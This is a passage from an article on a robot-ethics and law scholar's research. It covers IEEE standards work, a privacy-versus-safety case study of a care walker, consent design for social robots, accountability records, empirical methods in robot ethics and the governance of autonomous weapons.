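In June 2026 the same IEEE committee started P7027, a project on safety and trust in people's relationships with robots at home and in schools. IEEE SA lists a different chair and working group for it, and it may have no connection with Weng's project.

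Weng also joined the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's technical committee on robot ethics in November 2023 and was its co-chair by early 2025. He was a guest editor for a special issue on robot ethics of the society's magazine, and an associate editor for the society's 2026 conference on human-robot communication. Outside the IEEE, he was an associate editor of the *International Journal of Social Robotics* from 2018 to 2020. Since 2022 he has helped select papers for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law.

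### Grants and the symposium

Weng's largest commitment is a seven-year award, running from April 2023 to March 2030, from FOREST, a JST programme for long-term research. JST chose the project in its 2022 round. In the JST summary, Weng argues that academics working on AI governance concentrate on software and so miss the safety and ethical risks that arise when AI has a body. He proposes to use the P7017 standards to achieve ethical design, and to build on that to develop a new governance framework for social robots.

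The FOREST project therefore depends on a standard that does not yet exist, although it can continue without one because the Living Lab and the experiments don't need IEEE approval. According to a 2024 progress report to JST, Kyushu University had given ethical clearance for three experiments with social robots. If P7017 lapses, Weng has until 2030 to find another way to get the findings to manufacturers.

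His smaller grants also moved from legal theory to design. From July 2022 to March 2025, the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded a project on value-sensitive design, a method for building people's values into technology, and its use in data governance. A Tohoku programme for young leaders also supported his work in 2022–2023 with Enrico Francesconi, one of the specialists he had interviewed a decade earlier about CHINA-LII's subject. They used legal ontologies, structured models of legal concepts that a computer can process, to guide robot design.

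Three grants that began in 2026 and run until March 2028 fund his work on newer topics. They cover the ethics of robots that tell white lies, a joint project with National Taiwan University comparing robot design across cultures, and the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapons grant is the furthest from his earlier work, since weapons are meant to cause the harm that Safety Intelligence was supposed to prevent.

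A series of symposia also began with FOREST funding. The first, at Tohoku in July 2023, was mostly invitation-only but included a two-hour open session (Tohoku University, 2023). In November 2024 Weng organised a public symposium at Kyushu University, where Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich gave the keynote on AI and robot ethics. The 2025 programme from Kyushu University covered topics including consent to social robots in Norway and Japan and the moral status of machines made partly of living tissue. Many speakers across the series were also members of the P7017 group.

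For 2026 the meeting became the International Symposium on Social Robots and Ethical Design (iSRED), with peer-reviewed proceedings and Weng as general chair. The programme for 10 November included two talks he co-wrote, one on how emotional robots should tell people about privacy and the other on whether previous experience with AI changes how people see a robot called MOODBOT.

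## What has Weng's research with engineers produced since 2017?

At Tohoku, Weng could study machines that engineers were building. One that recurs in his papers is a prototype armrest-type walker, made by a Japanese healthcare robot company, that helps elderly or disabled people stand up. Because an algorithm decides when to lift, the prototype needs only one caregiver, while existing machines of this kind need at least two. Weng and Hirata (2022) used the walker as a test case for ethical design in *Design-Centered HRI Governance for Healthcare Robots*.

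### The walker's sensors

To lift at the right moment, the walker has to detect what its user is doing. It uses only built-in pressure and distance sensors rather than a camera, which would also record the user's face, the room and anyone else in it. From the sensor readings, the software models the user's body as a set of connected links and calculates its centre of gravity. Seven features of this calculation go into a support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that learns from examples how to separate two groups, in this case people who are just sitting and people who are leaning as they sit. The result determines when the motor starts.

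Weng and Hirata present this as data minimisation, the principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that nobody should collect more personal data than their purpose requires. The protection is built into the hardware, so it works even if the user never reads a privacy policy.

Using fewer sensors makes the device less safe. The algorithm may mistake someone leaning over to pick up a slipper for someone about to stand. If the armrest then rises, it may frighten the user or, in the worst case, cause a fall. More sensors would let the software distinguish more states and make fewer such mistakes, but they would also collect more data. Weng and Hirata conclude that designers have to strike a balance, but they don't say where it should lie. Their paper is a conceptual case study and uses no empirical data.

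The same conflict affects most robots that work outside factories. The law firm CMS points out in *Data protection and Physical AI* that a conventional safety scanner sends a single bit to signal that someone has entered the protected area. A robot without a fence needs detailed images of everyone nearby to make the same decision.

For the walker, safety should probably take priority over privacy, since a broken hip is worse than an extra pressure reading. Deleting the readings soon after each lift might also protect privacy better than removing a sensor. Weng and Hirata come close to saying this about smart speakers, where their real concern is that companies keep recordings too long.

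### Asking for consent without a form

A consent form signed on arrival at a care home would not suit the walker well. A resident with dementia may not remember signing it, and roommates and visitors will not have signed it. A signature is also little evidence of whether a resident wants a machine to measure them on a particular morning two months later.

The difficulty is greater in Weng's work for the Moonshot programme. In a 2021 talk, he described robots that people would share like rental bicycles or skis, in shops and sports facilities as well as nursing homes. According to Chuang's 2022 account of the talk for Digital Law Asia, the robots would also limit their help to raise people's self-efficacy, their belief that they can do something themselves. Such a robot would serve strangers all day and estimate how confident they felt, though few people would guess that a walker was doing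 this.

A care robot both handles the patient and collects data, so consent to it also has two parts. In *A Comparative Data Protection Analysis of Healthcare Robot* (2023), Weng compares two types of informed consent, presumably consent to treatment and consent to data use, to define a new type for human-robot interaction. The paper also examines how the new type would fare under European, American and Japanese data protection law. In a 2022 talk for the University of Hong Kong's *Data Governance for Social Robots*, Weng presented design as a way to obtain this new type of consent.

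The walker could say that it is about to measure how the user leans, and ask whether to continue. A light on the armrest could stay on while it records, which would also let visitors know. Before lifting, the armrest could move a centimetre and stop, so that the user can refuse by sitting back. These signals come when the user has a decision to make.

Weng and Francesconi published a conference paper on privacy communication by robots in 2023. In *AI-Assisted design for better privacy communication in human-robot co-existence*, Autto, Haapio and Weng (2024) discussed information design, which uses plain language and reusable patterns to make legal messages easier to follow. They suggested that tools such as ChatGPT could help with the design work.

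A robot's appearance also affects what people believe about their privacy. In *To Smile or Not to Smile*, a study of delivery robots, participants rated an expressive robot called Dax as warmer and more competent. But a more prominent head with a visible camera made people worry about data storage. That worry was useful because it reflected something true about the robot, and a manufacturer that wanted fewer complaints could hide the camera. The study concludes that making a robot expressive does not replace the need for transparency.

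### The 2020 experiment

Weng tested part of this in the laboratory with Svetlana Gulyaeva, Jana Winter, Andrei Slavescu and Hirata. The *2019 Fiscal Year Research-status Report* in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, describes a plan to use real healthcare robots to check how well three variables in the GDPR worked in practice. The team ended up using NAO, a small general-purpose humanoid. They wrote three scenarios and compared styles of interaction using subjective and objective measures.

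In a summary for KAKEN, Weng reported that a robot's embodiment "will have an influence on current GDPR", without giving the number of participants or the size of any effect. This presumably means that how well the same legal duty protects people depends on the body of the machine that carries it out. That is plausible, and it would matter to legislators who write one consent rule for both websites and robots. But a result from NAO may not apply to a walker, which has no face and holds a person's weight.

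The title of *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) suggests that informing people about a social robot may not be enough to give them control. The paper cites research on people who trusted a robot too much at secure university dormitories, and on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A robot that is good at asking for consent may also get it too easily. For example, a resident may understand what the walker records and still agree because refusing feels rude.

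Weng's work only partly answers this objection. Kyushu University's *Are we ready for the ethical challenges of AI and robots?* (2024), a press release about a book he co-edited, warns that older people may see a robotic caregiver as a true companion, and calls for ethical guidelines. Weng tests designs on people, but to address the objection, the tests would have to count refusals as well as measure understanding. If far fewer people refuse when a friendly voice gives them the same information as a plain screen, the voice is persuading them.

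### Finding out why someone fell

Consent does not determine who is responsible if the walker lifts at the wrong time. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Weng and Hirata find the article easy to apply to software that ranks patients for treatment, but much harder to apply to a robot such as ROBEAR, an experimental Japanese nursing robot that lifts patients out of bed. An injury might come from the software's decision, the way the hardware carried it out, or both. They call for official guidelines on which medical services Article 22 covers and on how to judge fault and causation.

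In 2019, Takeda, Hirata, Weng and three co-authors proposed an accountable design for robots that physically support people. As Weng and Hirata describe it, the design uses a system modelling language, a notation for the parts of a complex machine and their connections, to link the SVM to every sensor and motor. An engineer can then see how the robot plans to act and which components were active when something went wrong. The design also adds an "expression level" between the algorithm's output and the robot's movement, where an interface can alert the user to what is about to happen. A 2020 paper by the same team covered spoken guidance for people standing up. According to Tohoku University, related work on a robot that helps people stand, walk and sit won a lecture award from Japan's Society of Instrument and Control Engineers in December 2022.

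After a fall, such a record could show that the SVM's output was "leaning" and that the motor started a moment later. It would not show why the SVM chose that label, but a court may not need to know. The court would need the readings from before the accident, but a strict deletion policy would have removed them. A sensible compromise would be to hold the last few minutes of data temporarily and save them only after a fall.

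In a 2021 paper on "coarse ethics", Takashi Izumo and Weng consider how much accuracy an explanation may lose. A walker might, for example, calculate a patient's risk of falling on a scale from 0 to 100 but show the nurse only "low", "medium" or "high". At a minimum, Izumo and Weng require such a simplification to cover enough of the cases and preserve their order, so that a patient with a higher score never gets a lower label. They consider it justified if the exact version would be impracticable or if a person needs a different perspective from a machine's. The two minimum conditions are clear and easy to check, but they are weak. A display with only "safe" and "unsafe" could meet both and still hide the difference between a score of 51 and one of 99.

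Weng is more sceptical about regulating algorithms. He and Hirata argue that an algorithm is only a tool, so banning one may lead hospitals to use something just as bad or worse, and may stop the development of a method that would later have improved patients' health. They cite the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who prefers reforms that respond to specific problems. This is a good argument against banning SVMs, but not against a law that requires any lifting robot, whatever its software, to pass a safety test. Design can't replace such a law, because a manufacturer can leave out the light on the armrest unless it is required to include one. Weng seems to accept this, as he told Kyushu University in 2024 that governance needs to "balance enforceability and flexibility".

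### Taoism and the Cambridge handbook

Designers who build values into robots have to decide whose values to use. In 2019, Weng, Hirata, Osamu Sakura and Yusuke Sugahara published an article on Taoism's influence on ethically aligned design, the IEEE's name for building ethical values into autonomous systems. In February 2024, Weng, Haruka Maeda and Sakura argued in the Japanese magazine *Kagaku* that culture is important to how people and AI live together.

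Religion is an uncertain guide for an engineer, though. Taoism includes both a philosophy of not forcing things and a popular religion with temples and gods, and followers of either may disagree about robots. One reader of the Taoist classics might want the walker to interfere as little as possible, while another might object to having a machine in the room at all. A designer who knows that a resident grew up near a Taoist temple still knows very little about whether she minds a camera, and would have to ask her or at least survey people like her.

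Weng and Gabriele Trovato helped edit a 2021 journal issue on religion in robotics, and in 2023 they published a retrospective on SanTO, a Christian robot.

They also wrote a chapter on religious settings for *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, published in November 2024. Weng edited the book with Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo, whose earlier handbook on AI law had included his "Robot Law 1.0". Kyushu University calls the 2024 handbook the first book specifically on the law, policy and regulation of human-robot interaction. *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, the editors' opening chapter, limits the subject to AI-enabled, expressive, humanoid robots to which users attribute human qualities.

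The 46 chapters go well beyond Weng's own interests. According to Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's (2024) summary in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, they cover family law and emotional attachment, free speech, tax, and robots in outer space. One chapter critically analyses consent, and another discusses legal personality and the "Android Fallacy", roughly the mistake of treating a robot as a person because it looks like one. That fallacy could count against Weng's old proposal to give humanoids a special status. Besides the chapter with Trovato, Weng wrote the introduction and conclusion with his co-editors and a chapter of his own on ethical design and standards, where he proposes IEEE standards as one answer to the AI Pacing Problem.

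### From thought experiments to evidence

Much of robot ethics consists of thought experiments, including arguments about robots that nobody has built. *Beyond Speculative Ethics in HRI?* had already criticised treating robots as one uniform group, because this leads to worries about unrealistic designs. In December 2025, Weng, David Torabi, Jim Torresen, Zonghao Dong and Hirata addressed the problem in an *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* article on combining thought experiments with empirical findings. Tohoku University lists the article as peer-reviewed. Weng and Torresen helped edit that issue of the magazine, which Torresen, Laschi and colleagues introduced in *Robot Ethics* (2025). The same five authors presented a paper on the "empirical turn" at a major robotics conference in June 2026.

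Weng gives his reasons in a research statement for Kyushu University. He writes that work on the ethical and legal issues of technology often relies on logical analysis, and that empirical methods let researchers understand the disputes more scientifically and objectively.

This is partly right. Suppose the walker tells a nervous patient that standing up will be easy, although it probably won't be. An experiment can measure whether more patients then try, and whether they trust the robot less when they find out. Those facts matter, and a philosopher who guesses at them may be wrong. But an experiment can't settle whether a care home may deceive its patients for their own good. The thought experiment still helps separate the deception from its effects, so that people can judge each. Combining the two methods therefore makes more sense than replacing one with the other.

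Two conference papers from August 2026 apply the empirical approach. In one, Diana S. Lindblom, Weng, Torresen and two others compare what users in Norway and Japan think about informed consent to social robots in public and private spaces. The study seems to have grown out of a plan that Lindblom, then publishing as Diana Saplacan, made during a stay at Tohoku. In *Sharing the experience from the stay in Japan* (2023), she proposed showing people how TIAGo, a service robot, and Lovot, a cuddly companion robot, perform the same kinds of task. The tasks included guiding visitors, taking temperatures at a hospital entrance, and recording when someone at home slept and took medicine.

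The comparison was well chosen, because Saplacan suspected that cuteness could work as a dark pattern. If people let Lovot record their medicines but refused TIAGo, they would have given the cute robot a permission that the facts about the data did not justify. That plan was about perceived privacy, but the published paper is about consent, so the design may have changed. A difference between two countries would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from culture, privacy law or experience with robots. Saplacan noted that robots are less common in Japan than Westerners imagine.

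In the other paper, Danyang Liu and Weng examine whom the public holds liable for accidents with zoomorphic (animal-like) robots, and how the context of the accident and people's general attitudes affect that judgment. Tohoku University lists both papers without sample sizes or results.

The liability survey revisits Weng's 2015 comparison between robots and pets. The comparison is most tempting, and perhaps most misleading, when the robot is shaped like a dog. If people blame the owner when a robot looks like a pet but blame the manufacturer when the same machine looks like an appliance, legislators should be wary of relying on such intuitions.

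### Autonomous weapons

Weng has also applied his interest in standards to weapons. In March 2026 he and Khadija Imranova published an article in *Advanced Robotics* on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They use the concept of "meaningful human control", which requires a person to keep enough control over the use of force to be responsible for it.

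The phrase has become popular with governments that want a treaty. But *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, objects that it is not a recognised military term. The phrase is a good example of open texture. A commander who chooses one target after an hour's study clearly has control, and one who learns of an attack afterwards clearly doesn't. An operator who has three seconds to approve each target on a screen is somewhere in between.

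Imranova and Weng look to socio-technical standards. Kyushu University's press release lists IEEE standards on identifying values, transparency, fail-safe design and empathic AI. Some of these could make the phrase more precise. A transparency standard might require a record of why the system proposed a target, and a fail-safe standard might specify what the system does when it loses contact with its operator. Weng had reason to look beyond the weapon's own software, since in 2022 he and Hirata wrote that Ronald Arkin's architecture for making military robots obey the laws of war worked only in very narrow circumstances.

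The release also recommends living labs, where developers test technology in everyday surroundings with its future users, to find safety measures without stifling innovation through too much regulation. This suits walkers much better than weapons. The people most at risk from a weapon will not volunteer for its trials, and many governments would welcome regulation that held back autonomous weapons. Voluntary standards also bind only the armed forces that choose to follow them. By March 2026 there was still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, although the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions had already appeared in recent conflicts. Standards may be the best available option in the meantime, but they would be far more useful as technical detail under a binding agreement.

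### Forthcoming books

Tohoku University lists three books for 2027 with contributions by Weng. *Social Robots and Ethical Design*, announced by Springer for January, includes work with Torabi, Takeda, Dong and Hirata on "experimental governance", a phrase from its subtitle. *Robot Ethics in Practice*, with Torresen, Lindblom and others, is due from Springer in March.

The third, Edward Elgar's *Research Handbook on Law in the Age of Superintelligence*, is also due in January. Weng and Hirata touched on its subject in 2022, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that AI could go from human level to far beyond it very quickly. They wrote that regulators would then have no time to improve the law gradually. Special zones and living labs both depend on having time to do this.
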